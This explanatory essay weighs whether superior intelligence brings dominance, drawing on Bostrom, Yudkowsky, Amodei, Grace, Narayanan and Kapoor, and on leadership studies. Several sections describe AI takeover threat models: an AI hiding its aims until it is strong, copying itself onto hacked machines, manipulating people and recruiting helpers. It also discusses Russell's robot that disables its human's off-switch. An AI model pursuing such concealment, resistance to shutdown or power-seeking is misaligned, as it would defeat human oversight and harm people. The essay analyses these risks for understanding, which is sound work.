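# Is Intelligence Enough for Dominance, and Can Irrational or Unpredictable Behaviour Help the Less Capable Side?

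## The claim and the meaning of its terms

Many arguments about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) assume that when two agents want incompatible things and one predicts and plans far better than the other, the better planner gets its way. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, whether a person, an animal, a company or a program. People have also applied this assumption to generals, chess players and the human species as a whole.

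Critics of the premise make two claims, often together. The insufficiency claim is that greater intelligence is not enough for dominance, because money, numbers, weapons, law and luck also decide contests, so a much cleverer agent can still lose. Adam Elkus's essay *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, in The New Atlantis, for example, complains that predictions of AI apocalypse overrate raw intelligence. The more surprising irrationality claim is that irrational or unpredictable behaviour can be adaptive against a more capable rival, roughly because a planner needs forecasts and such behaviour makes them less reliable.

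Power is the ability to bring about outcomes that others oppose. Dominance is lasting power over rivals who cannot reverse it, so winning one battle, or every game of chess, does not amount to dominance.

Either claim could be true while the other is false. A landlord with a deed and a court behind him can evict a tenant who is twice as clever. That supports the insufficiency claim, but neither of them behaves irrationally, and the tenant would gain nothing by doing so. If a hare survives more chases by dodging at random than by running straight, unpredictability helps it, but the people who own the field, the dogs and the guns still decide whether any hares live there. The irrationality claim compares two ways for the same weak agent to behave, whereas dominance is a relation between two agents. A tactic might usefully raise the weaker side's chances from one in a hundred to one in twenty,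 and the stronger side would still nearly always win.

### What "intelligence" refers to

The plausibility of the insufficiency claim depends heavily on how one defines intelligence, and researchers have never agreed on a definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, searched published definitions for common features. Most definitions treat intelligence as a property of an individual agent interacting with an environment, relate it to success at some goal, and make it depend on how well the agent adapts to different objectives and surroundings. Legg and Hutter built their own definition from these features: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They also doubted that any definition could be objectively the correct one.

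If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, the claim that intelligence is not enough for dominance comes close to contradicting itself. To dominate a rival is to achieve goals that the rival opposes, so an agent that keeps losing would be the less intelligent one, and "the more intelligent side wins" would be true by definition. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

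If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, saying that the more intelligent side lost is nearly a contradiction. But according to *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, intelligence is not the ability to deal with one fixed and known environment. A real conflict is one particular environment, so an agent with a better record across a thousand others can still lose in it. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that a server running a language model achieves nothing in a desert without a power source, and that humans do no better in the deep sea or at the centre of a star. They argue that any weighting of all possible goals and environments into a single scale would be arbitrary. If so, there may be no definite answer to which of two agents is more intelligent when their strengths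 are very different.

In the narrow sense, intelligence is skill at abstract, scientific and technical reasoning, roughly what IQ tests measure. The claim that intelligence is not enough for dominance is easy to support in this sense, since mathematicians and physicists do not generally govern countries. It is so easy to support that the people it is meant to answer probably have a broader sense in mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the AI debate, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest", which presumably include persuasion and politics.

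Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known version of this reply in *The Power of Intelligence*. He complains that people take "intelligence" to mean book smarts, like those of a chess grandmaster who lacks social skills. They therefore say that professional success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". They also say that intelligence is no match for a gun, and ask where an AI would get money. He answers that human intelligence produced both guns and money. His standard example of intelligence is the human being, an animal without claws, armour or venom that built nuclear weapons and left footprints on the Moon.

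Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the point in 2025 on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn’t intelligence overrated?* they accept that nerds don't run the world. They use "intelligence" to mean what separates humans from mice, not nerds from jocks, and they include an orator's skill at moving a crowd as well as an engineer's skill at reaching the Moon.

This works as an answer to the point about charisma. Reading a room and choosing words are things that brains do, and a definition of intelligence that excludes them leaves out much of what makes people effective. The part about guns and money is weaker. Minds did invent both, but it took very many minds and a long time. We can't infer from this how quickly an intelligent agent that starts without such resources could get them from rivals who already hold them. The comparison with mice has a similar gap,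 since it compares a whole species, with its accumulated tools and institutions, to another species, rather than one bright individual to a society.

An argument for the danger can also go wrong by using the broad sense of intelligence but offering evidence only for the narrow sense, such as a program's high marks on a reasoning test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, and that this doesn't justify conclusions about their other abilities. Whether a given machine has all the abilities included in the broad sense is a factual question that can't be settled by definition.

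The broad sense of intelligence is the useful one for testing the insufficiency claim, provided it covers only abilities. In this sense, intelligence is every mental ability that helps an agent predict events and reach its goals, including social skill. Allies, weapons, wealth and legal authority do not count, even though minds produced them. The more capable agent is the side that predicts and plans better across most tasks, whatever resources it starts with. Under these definitions, the more capable agent can lose, and we can check how often it does.

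### Being able to dominate and wanting to

A separate objection is that intelligence does not create a motive to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published by Scientific American in 2019, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance. They trace the confusion to our descent from often violent primates, among whom cleverness helped with social rank. Intelligence, they write, no more generates a drive to dominate than horns do. It is a means of achieving goals, which in animals come from natural selection. As evidence from other intelligent animals, they cite female Asian elephants, which live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy while the males fight over mates, and orangutans, which live mostly alone. They conclude that dominance-seeking is more closely tied to testosterone than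 to intelligence. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they need not have any such instinct.

The standard reply, which researchers call instrumental convergence, is that an agent can seek control without any instinct for it, because control is useful for almost any goal. In a public thread preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a commenter, Elliot Olds, argued to LeCun that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market has a reason to resist shutdown and gain power, since both help it make money. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a minimal model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Let the coffee be worth 1 and the chance of being switched off be *p*. Leaving the human alone is then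 worth 1 − *p* on average and pressing the button is worth 1, so the best plan includes pressing the button however small *p* is, even though the model includes no hatred or ambition.

LeCun answered that the robot's interest in survival ends once it has delivered the coffee, and that only astonishingly foolish engineers would leave safeguards out of such a machine's objective. People fit brakes to cars, which would also kill people without them. Russell replied that Facebook, LeCun's own employer, had maximised clicks for years and then stopped because that was the wrong objective. Zador objected to the model itself, arguing that unless the robot is omnipotent, killing people is risky for it because others will retaliate. In the same arithmetic, if pressing the button brings retaliation that stops the robot with probability *r*, pressing is worth 1 − *r* and is the better choice only when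 *r* is smaller than *p*.

Neither side quite won this debate. Alex Turner, who has studied power-seeking mathematically, complained in his *review of debate on instrumental convergence* that the participants should have been arguing about how likely seeking power is to be optimal, given one's beliefs about the agent's objective. Even a sceptical essay, AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, grants that an agent which strictly maximises a numerical score of outcomes will, for many such scores though not all, quickly acquire an interest in controlling everything. The essay questions whether real AI systems would pursue goals that strictly.

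The size of *r* in Zador's objection depends on how well the robot can foresee, prevent or survive retaliation. Whether seizing control is worth it for the robot therefore depends partly on whether it would succeed, a consequence Zador may not have intended. The insufficiency and irrationality claims take a conflict as given and are about who would win it, so they need no theory of why it began. LeCun made an argument of this kind in the same thread when he remarked that a virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.

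### Four things people call irrational

The irrationality claim also needs a definition of "irrational". The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) defines a rational agent as one that always takes the action with the highest expected utility given the available information. An action's expected utility is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Irrational behaviour is therefore behaviour that doesn't serve the agent's own goals given what it knows. But in ordinary speech the word covers at least four things, which have very different effects on an opponent.

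Unpredictable behaviour can be fully rational. A commuter who rolls a die each morning to pick one of six routes to work is choosing at random. The commuter has no reason for taking a particular route on a given day, and nobody can predict the next choice better than chance. The policy of choosing at random may still be sensible, for instance if someone the commuter wants to avoid is waiting on one of the routes.

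Systematic bias is error in the same direction each time. A gambler who has seen five reds in a row at roulette bets on black, believing that black is due. This mistake makes the gambler easier to predict. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite work by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that models of human choice did significantly worse when they treated people as rational agents with random noise added than when they included people's actual biases. Chan and colleagues also found that an observer with the correct model of an agent's irrationality can draw better inferences from that agent than from a rational one.

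A man who refuses to back down might spend £5,000 on lawyers over a strip of garden worth £200. Each payment leaves him worse off by his own reckoning. He is also quite predictable, and he may intend to be, because the next neighbour will hesitate to move the fence.

A strange move is one that the opponent has rarely met, like an underarm serve in a club tennis match. Its strangeness is weak evidence of whether it is a good move or a bad one. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi treat a related case as merely perceived irrationality, in which an observer wrongly judges an agent irrational because the observer is mistaken about the agent's goals or understands the game differently.

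Irrational behaviour by definition fails to serve the agent's goals, yet it can sometimes help the agent, mostly because a single act can be irrational while the general policy behind it is rational. The litigious neighbour loses money on this dispute but may gain from being known as someone who litigates. The commuter cannot justify Tuesday's route but can justify choosing routes by rolling a die. The gambler's bias is harder to defend because it serves him neither on this bet nor as a habit. Any defence of it has to rest on something else, perhaps the conditions in which the habit evolved.

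### Two meanings of "adaptive"

In biology, a behaviour is adaptive if the animals that show it leave more surviving descendants than similar animals that don't. In the strategic sense, a behaviour is adaptive if it brings the agent better results, judged by its own goals, than the alternatives would. Contraception often serves a person's goals but leaves them with fewer descendants. A salmon that dies after spawning has done well only in the biological sense.

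Neither sense matches economists' idea of rationality, which is consistency of choice. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* summarises an argument by Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio that economic consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for biologically adaptive behaviour. Some animals try options that yield less food in the short term, to check whether their surroundings have changed. Their choices can then appear to run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which an economist would call irrational even though the behaviour is adaptive.

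Evidence from animals also needs care when applied to a single contest. Natural selection works on averages, so a trait can spread even though many of the animals that carry it get eaten. An agent facing one conflict that it must not lose therefore can't rely on a trait just because it helps animals on average.

The kind of contest matters too. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or a bet between two friends, whatever one side gains the other loses. No outcome is better for both players than another, so they have nothing to bargain over. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that such purely conflicting interests are rare in the real world, where rivals usually share some interests, if only in avoiding a ruinous fight. Refusing to back down depends on that shared interest. The threat of a lawsuit that would impoverish both neighbours has force only because both want to avoid it. The commuter's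 die doesn't depend on a shared interest, so it works just as well against somebody who only wants to harm him.

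## Why a more capable agent is expected to win

The standard argument begins with prediction. A more capable agent can better forecast what its rival will do, so it can prepare for the few likely moves and ignore the rest. It also considers more plans of its own, so it is more likely to find one its rival has not guarded against. Some plans lead to new technology that can change the contest, as cannon did when they made castle walls easier to breach. A computer program may also think faster than a person, and it can run as many copies of itself as it has machines for. A good planner that is still weaker than its rival has a reason to hide its aims and cooperate until it is stronger, so the rival may not learn of the conflict until too late to win.

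Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the best-known version of these steps. It names six tasks at which an AI might far outdo everyone else, and calls each such advantage a cognitive superpower. The tasks are improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic production. An AI doesn't need to start with all six superpowers, because it can often use one to gain another. A program that excels only at AI research can rewrite itself until it is good at strategy too, and one that excels at hacking can steal the computing power it needs to rewrite itself.

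In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI becomes better than its developers at improving AI and then grows quickly in capability. It prepares in secret and acts openly only once it no longer needs to hide. By then it has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for one agent to achieve complete world domination. He argues that whether any agent gains such an advantage depends largely on how fast AI improves. If an AI went from human level to far beyond it within days, no competitor would have time to catch up. If that took decades, several competitors would probably stay close together.

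*AI can win a conflict against us*, a page on AISafety.info, lists practical routes by which an AI could do so. It could make money on financial markets, manipulate people using detailed psychological models, break into computers and install copies of itself there, or design weapons. As an example of the first route, the page cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the anonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions without doing anything that required being human.

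In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the danger as a national security threat. He imagines a country of 50 million people who are each far more capable than any Nobel laureate and think ten times as fast as we do. He writes that this country would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. The best counterargument he can find is that AI systems have no bodies. He answers that they could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, and that people already do a lot of work for others they have never met.

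*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes a stronger claim than that a more capable agent has a fairly good shot at winning. Its sixth chapter is titled "We'd Lose". A review in Lawfare lists whether a hostile AI would actually succeed as one of three questions the book doesn't settle.

### Expecting defeat without foreseeing the moves

People who hear this argument often ask how exactly the AI would win. Yudkowsky and Soares think that one can predict it would win without being able to say how. In the middle of their book, they tell one possible story, about an AI named Sable, but the argument does not depend on its details.

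*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* uses the chess program Stockfish to explain why a more capable agent is expected to win. Predicting Stockfish's moves requires being at least as good at chess as Stockfish, but anybody can predict that it will beat them. This is possible, even though the moves fully determine the result, because the rules of chess have far more consequences than any player can work out. When a stronger player's move surprises you, you learn that it is probably better than you thought, and you lower your estimate of your chances.

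The same reasoning is familiar outside chess. A homeowner can be confident that a locksmith will open the front door, even without knowing which tool the locksmith will use. That confidence comes from the many doors locksmiths have already opened, and it would be much lower if the job were to open a bank vault or win a lawsuit.

The chess engine Stockfish beats every human, even though it can misjudge a position that a beginner would read correctly. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts its rating at about 3,700, against a human record of 2,882. On the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts the score, that gap implies odds of roughly 100 to 1 in its favour against Magnus Carlsen at his best. The comparison is rough, because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines. The essay also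 shows a blocked position that Stockfish judges to be winning for White, although a beginner can see that it is a draw because White's extra pieces have no way through. Finding one task that an AI does badly therefore doesn't show that the AI would lose.

But a record in one contest is weak evidence about another. In chess, both sides start with equal forces, see the whole board and cannot call for help. AISafety.info, which compares a superintelligence with Carlsen, says the inference matters only if there is a large and complex space of strategies to search. Carlsen cannot beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, for example. AISafety.info adds that the real world is complex enough, which is true, but complexity alone does not make better thinking win. A national lottery has millions of possible tickets, and the cleverest buyer does no better than anyone else. The inference also needs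 a contest in which better thinking has produced wins.

Nothing has ever taken over the world, so there is no track record to judge from. People who expect the more capable agent to win have to argue from other contests, such as chess, hacking and the human treatment of chimpanzees. How far each of these carries over is a matter of judgement. A program that has broken into a thousand company networks will probably break into the next one, but its record is weaker evidence that it could keep what it stole once the police, the banks and a few governments were looking for it.

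### What a small advantage is worth

Greater intelligence might improve the odds only slightly in some important contests. *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?*, a post on the same forum, argues that no level of intelligence can predict a decision's outcome when information is lacking, so a vastly more intelligent AI might only find an action with a 48% chance of success instead of 45%. The post tentatively suggests that most important decisions are like this.

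This advantage hardly shows in a single decision. If each side makes one such choice, the better agent succeeds while the other fails about 26% of the time, the reverse happens about 23% of the time, and they do equally well in the remaining half.

A small advantage in each decision becomes clear over many decisions. Suppose each side makes *n* independent decisions, and the better agent succeeds with probability 0.48 each time and the other with probability 0.45. The better agent leads by 0.03*n* successes on average. Luck also changes the lead, typically by about 0.7√*n* (the standard deviation, which is the square root of *n* × (0.48 × 0.52 + 0.45 × 0.55)). The average lead grows in proportion to *n*, while the effect of luck grows only in proportion to √*n*, so with enough decisions the lead is much larger.

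After 100 decisions, the better agent leads by 3 on average, but luck typically shifts the lead by about 7 in either direction. The better agent finishes ahead about 64% of the time and level about 5% of the time, or roughly two wins in three if ties are split evenly. After 1,000 decisions, the average lead is 30 and luck typically shifts it by about 22, so the better agent finishes ahead about nine times in ten. After 10,000 decisions, it almost always finishes ahead.

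This calculation assumes that the decisions are independent. A general who relies on the same wrong map a hundred times has made closer to one decision than a hundred. The calculation also assumes that both sides survive to the end. If every decision carries a 1% risk of ruin that skill cannot reduce, an agent survives 100 decisions about 37% of the time and 1,000 decisions less than once in 20,000 attempts. It will probably be ruined before a small advantage has time to show. Programs can partly avoid this problem, because destroying one copy does not ruin an agent that has others elsewhere.

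Finishing ahead is also far from dominance. After 1,000 decisions the average totals are 480 and 450, and the side with 450 successes can still compete. A small edge grows into dominance only if each success makes later ones more likely, as when a company spends its profits on better machines. Katja Grace, in her AI Impacts essay on gaps in the case for AI risk, separates two assumptions here using an imaginary Charlotte and David. The first is that if Charlotte has more control than David today, her share will be larger still tomorrow. The second is that if Charlotte is more intelligent, her share will grow even when David starts with more of everything else. Grace finds both questionable. An AI that starts with few resources needs the second to hold, because compounding success initially helps David at least as much as Charlotte.

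A commenter under the post replies that the gap between a superintelligence and a person would be more like the gap between a person and a hamster than that between two or three Einsteins and one person. This makes the gap in ability larger but doesn't show that the odds change with it, since a person is no better than a hamster at guessing a coin toss. A better reply is that the example gives both agents the same sort of decision and only lets the cleverer one choose. A capable agent can also gather information first, look for an option its rival has missed, or avoid contests that depend on luck. A good poker player, for example, makes money partly by choosing which table to sit at. The value of these options depends on whether the agent can decline a fight, which it often can't do once its rival has noticed it.

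### Where more intelligence stops helping

In an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggests a more general approach, which is to ask about the marginal returns to intelligence. These are how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. In economics, the marginal return to labour or capital is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays fixed. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from hiring pilots.

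He lists five things that can hold an intelligent agent back. The outside world moves at its own speed, so an animal experiment may take months no matter who designs it. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so nobody can forecast them far ahead. Laws and habits hinder many plans, and the laws of physics rule out others.

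Amodei also gives the best reply to his own list. Most of these limits are firm in the short run but weaken later, because an intelligent agent can work on the limit itself, for instance by building a larger particle accelerator. He argues that returns to intelligence are already high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field, and a small number of researchers make such discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Scientists knew of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei therefore thinks that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as fast.

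He is writing there about the good a cooperative AI could do, and the list changes somewhat in a conflict. A hostile agent would not respect the law, but it would still face the people who enforce it. The slowness of the outside world matters more. A weaker side that already has factories, soldiers and bank accounts can use them today, while a smarter newcomer has to spend months or years acquiring its own. It has to avoid notice during that time, so the argument depends heavily on concealment.

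Some sceptics argue that intelligence itself has a limit. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted on the blog Noahpinion, compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder. Past some point the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, and further work barely improves it. Chollet accepts that smart humans are not quite at that point.

Grace considers the same issue task by task, using the term "headroom" for the room for improvement above human level. Noughts and crosses has none, and forks have very little, because existing ones already do nearly everything one could want. Arithmetic turned out to have a great deal, since people can hold only a few digits in mind at once. She expects contests between rivals to have a lot of headroom, because being slightly better than an opponent helps however good both already are. This favours the standard argument, since a struggle for power is such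 a contest. However, noughts and crosses is also a contest, and a player who defends adequately can always force a draw.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that there was no reason for evolution on the savannah to have brought humans to the maximum at either task. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they were comparing AI with trained teams using good data and simple software, not with unaided brains, and that such teams can already get nearly all the achievable accuracy. Results can settle at least the forecasting part of this disagreement.

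### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection would stand even if both predictions failed. They divide the loose idea of intelligence into capability (what a system can do) and power (how far it can change the world). According to Kalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who fear superintelligence treat more capability as nearly the same as more power, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions, incentives and regulation stand between the two.

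They describe a long causal chain from a more capable AI to any effect on society in their later guide. Somebody has to build a product, users have to learn it, and organisations and sometimes laws have to change. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the harm the delay causes. Many limits on an AI's power therefore lie outside the AI, and it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For the same reason, they give little weight to the possibility of an AI rewriting itself into a better one, the step on which Bostrom's scenario mostly depends.

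The objection is strong against the idea that capability automatically brings power, but weaker against an agent that seeks power. Many of the outside limits depend on people's decisions, which such an agent can change by paying, deceiving or frightening people. Competition also weakens the limits. Kalish notes that the profit motive and the rivalry between the United States and China may push AI past obstacles that would otherwise slow it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits are external "and should be", so their thesis is partly a recommendation. A bank that lets a program move money without a second signature, for example, has removed one of those limits, even if other banks are slow to adopt the program.

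Grace illustrates the gap between capability and power by comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that other people built up and from institutions that let millions of strangers cooperate. So we should not expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to match what a whole society does. Even with the help of John von Neumann, perhaps the most gifted mathematician alive at the time, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years.

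The best reply is that AI could be many minds rather than one. Amodei expects that the machines used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would do ten million person-years of thinking in a year, far more than the Manhattan Project used, although on such a project they would still have to wait for somebody to build the uranium plants. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, and she says that the total quantity of AI thinking probably decides whether they could take over the world. They probably could if together they equalled a million present-day civilisations, but probably not if they amounted to slightly more than one von Neumann.

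She also argues that intelligence has a poor record against other advantages. Americans with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which falls far short of dominance. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". One could object that humans are too alike in intelligence for such comparisons to reveal much. Grace replies that in chess some 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst. Chess does show that human abilities vary widely, but it also shows that the better player wins almost every time when skill alone decides a contest. The modest effect of IQ on income may reflect how people come by money more than what a large gap in ability is worth. IQ also measures intelligence in the narrow sense, so the figures leave out much of what the standard argument relies on.

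AI systems might gain a great deal of power without humans losing theirs. Grace points out that control is not obviously a fixed quantity, and the philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, treats whether humans would lose power as a separate question. The usual argument for AI catastrophe can also be made about corporations, which pursue goals, seek power and do things that no individual could, yet few people expect a company such as Walmart to end civilisation. That may be because corporations consist of people, who can restrain them from inside, or because they are not clever or single-minded enough. Grace accepts that such differences may rescue the argument about AI, provided that its supporters state them as premises.

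### When the argument goes through

A trading firm with slightly better forecasts than its competitors is in a nearly ideal position to benefit from that advantage. It makes thousands of small, mostly unrelated bets, so no single loss ruins it, and it can reinvest its profits. It also has years of results in the same market to justify its confidence. Anyone betting against the firm should expect to lose overall, even without knowing which trades will lose them money. But if the same firm tries to overturn a new tax in court, it has one case before one judge, and its skill at forecasting prices hardly matters.

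A more capable agent can therefore expect to win when skill beyond its rival's level still helps, when it has either a large advantage or many chances to use a small one, and when it can survive its mistakes. To dominate, its gains must also compound faster than its rivals can reverse them, and it must either start with money, machines or helpers, or have enough time unobserved to get them.

Bostrom's scenario assumes each of these. Rapid self-improvement makes the AI's advantage large, copying itself protects it against ruin, and secrecy gives it time. An AI that improved over decades, in full view of people who controlled its computers and bank accounts, might end up just as intelligent but would have a much harder task.

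## What power depends on besides intelligence

A prime minister who loses an election is as intelligent as she was before it, but civil servants stop carrying out her instructions. She has lost her authority, which consists of other people believing that she has the right to give orders and expecting everyone else to obey. Wealth also depends on other people, because a fortune is mostly a set of records that banks, courts and land registries agree to honour. An intelligent newcomer might earn, steal or inherit authority or wealth, but wouldn't have either just by being intelligent.

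Patel's May 2026 essay centres on the argument that power comes mostly from "the authority and trust to get lots of people to collaborate with you". On this view, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate and that government gives him authority, and his brain alone would explain little of his power. Patel suspects that games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled our intuitions, because their rules isolate and reward one kind of strategic reasoning.

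Patel also distinguishes individuals from societies. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave, yet having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that a person's IQ predicts their income only modestly, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how the nation fares. Part of the national correlation probably arises because rich countries have better schools and food, which raise IQ. But Trevithick's example doesn't depend on that correlation, because the benefits of an invention often go to whoever can organise its use.

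Patel concludes that automated firms will probably outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", without any single AI outthinking everyone. People could still lose control of most of the economy to such firms. That makes a firm's customers, contracts and bank account worth watching, because the firm needs all three and its owners and the courts can interfere with them.

He uses "intelligence" in the narrow sense, but most of his argument also holds for the broad sense. For example, the same skill at winning trust brings very different amounts of power depending on who is already listening.

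### Plans that depend on other people

Cooperation is also unreliable. In his 2023 essay in The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus borrows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word "friction" for everything that disrupts a plan in practice, such as faulty reports, broken machines and, above all, other people.

His main example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which Putin planned largely in secret with a small circle of advisers. He needed to know whether Ukrainians would fight, he needed collaborators, and he wanted political unrest to weaken the government from inside. For all of this he relied on a chain of informants, spies and senior officers, each of whom had a reason to tell the next person what they wanted to hear. Putin therefore went to war with badly mistaken beliefs, although he had dictatorial control of a large state.

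Elkus complains that in stories of AI takeover only the humans encounter friction. He points out that people already outwit the software that manages them, as when Uber and Lyft drivers colluded to make the companies' software raise fares. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the American public health community could not get the public to wear masks, despite its enormous resources for processing information.

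The Putin example only partly supports the claim that intelligence is insufficient. It shows that power fails without good information, but a better forecaster might have discounted the flattery. Friction also hampers both sides of a war. The mask example is also weak, because health officials needed nearly everyone to comply, whereas a conspirator needs only a few helpers. Suppose one person in a hundred would help a hostile AI that approached them. After 500 approaches, the chance of at least one helper is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. But if another one in a hundred would report the approach to the police, the chance of at least one report is just as high. The outcome then depends on whether the helpers can do enough before the police act. Elkus grants that his objections don't decisively refute the takeover scenarios.

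### How well test scores predict who leads

More intelligent people are only slightly more likely to end up in charge, which suggests that intelligence does not readily become power. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) pooled 151 independent samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correcting for range restriction. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. On the corrected figure, intelligence accounts for about 7% of the variation in leadership (0.27 squared). If both follow bell curves, the more intelligent of two people chosen at random is also the better leader about 59% of the time.

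The correlation was stronger when researchers measured intelligence by other people's impressions than by written tests. This may be because seeming clever helps a person lead, or because people assume their leaders are clever.

Range restriction is the shrinking of a correlation in a sample that lacks part of the population's natural spread. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but among professional players, who are nearly all very tall, it says much less about who plays best. In the same way, a company that rarely promotes people with low test scores will find that scores say little about which of its managers do well. If selection acts on the test score, and the spread of scores among those selected is a fraction *u* of the spread in the population, a population correlation *r* becomes

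*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

When *r* and *u* are both 0.5, the correlation in the sample is only 0.28. Researchers can use the formula in reverse to estimate the correlation in the whole population, which is why the corrected figure in the meta-analysis is higher.

Swedish data largely avoid this problem because for decades the army tested almost every man at 18. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) matched the results for 1.3 million men with later records showing that about 26,000 of them had become chief executives. Each man took a written test of cognitive ability, and a psychologist interviewed him and rated what the study calls noncognitive ability, which includes social maturity, persistence and emotional stability.

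The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets above about $1.3 billion) scored higher than 83% of the population in cognitive ability and 92% in noncognitive ability, and was taller than 74%. Adams and colleagues estimated how much each trait raised a man's chances of becoming a chief executive, and gave noncognitive ability a weight of 58%, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. By their estimate, an extra centimetre of height raised his chances about as much as 0.9 extra IQ points.

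With the three traits combined in this way, the median large-company chief executive was ahead of 95% of the population, but that still left more than 60,000 men with a better combination. About 18,000 of them worked in management, more than a hundred times as many as there were large-company chief executives. This makes it hard to argue that they simply preferred another career. Connections, experience and timing presumably decided much of the rest, along with abilities that an army test at 18 doesn't capture. Inheritance mattered too. In family firms run by the founder or an heir, chief executives scored about half a standard deviation lower in cognitive ability than those of companies that no family controlled. (A standard deviation equals 15 points on most IQ scales.)

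Pay shows the same gap between ability and position. The median chief executive of a large company earned more than 99.9% of the population, but the three traits accounted for only about a tenth of his pay advantage.

Ability still matters. About 17% of large-company chief executives scored in the top 4% of the population on the cognitive test. Politics also seems to select for ability. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2016) found that Swedish municipal politicians are on average significantly smarter than the people they represent. Ability gets a person into the pool of candidates, and other things decide which candidate gets the job.

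### Leaders who are too clever for their group

Some evidence suggests that more intelligence can reduce a leader's standing. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested a theory that Simonton published in 1985. The theory assumes that people follow a leader only if they understand him, and that anyone cleverer than the leader will challenge him.

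The theory predicts that the ideal leader is about 18 IQ points above the group's average. Let *z* be the leader's intelligence, in standard deviations above that average, and let Φ(*z*) be the share of the group that scores below him. He can reach people up to one standard deviation below himself, a share of Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1), while the share who can outclass him is 1 − Φ(*z*). His influence is the first share minus the second, 2Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1) − 1. It peaks where the bell curve is twice as high at *z* − 1 as at *z*, which happens at *z* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2. For office staff with an average IQ of about 106, the best score would be about 124.

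Antonakis and colleagues studied 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. A total of 2,905 subordinates, peers and superiors rated the managers anonymously. The researchers had complete data, including scores on a 12-minute intelligence test, for 171 of the managers. Ratings of good leadership rose with the manager's score up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. The predicted peak was slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error.

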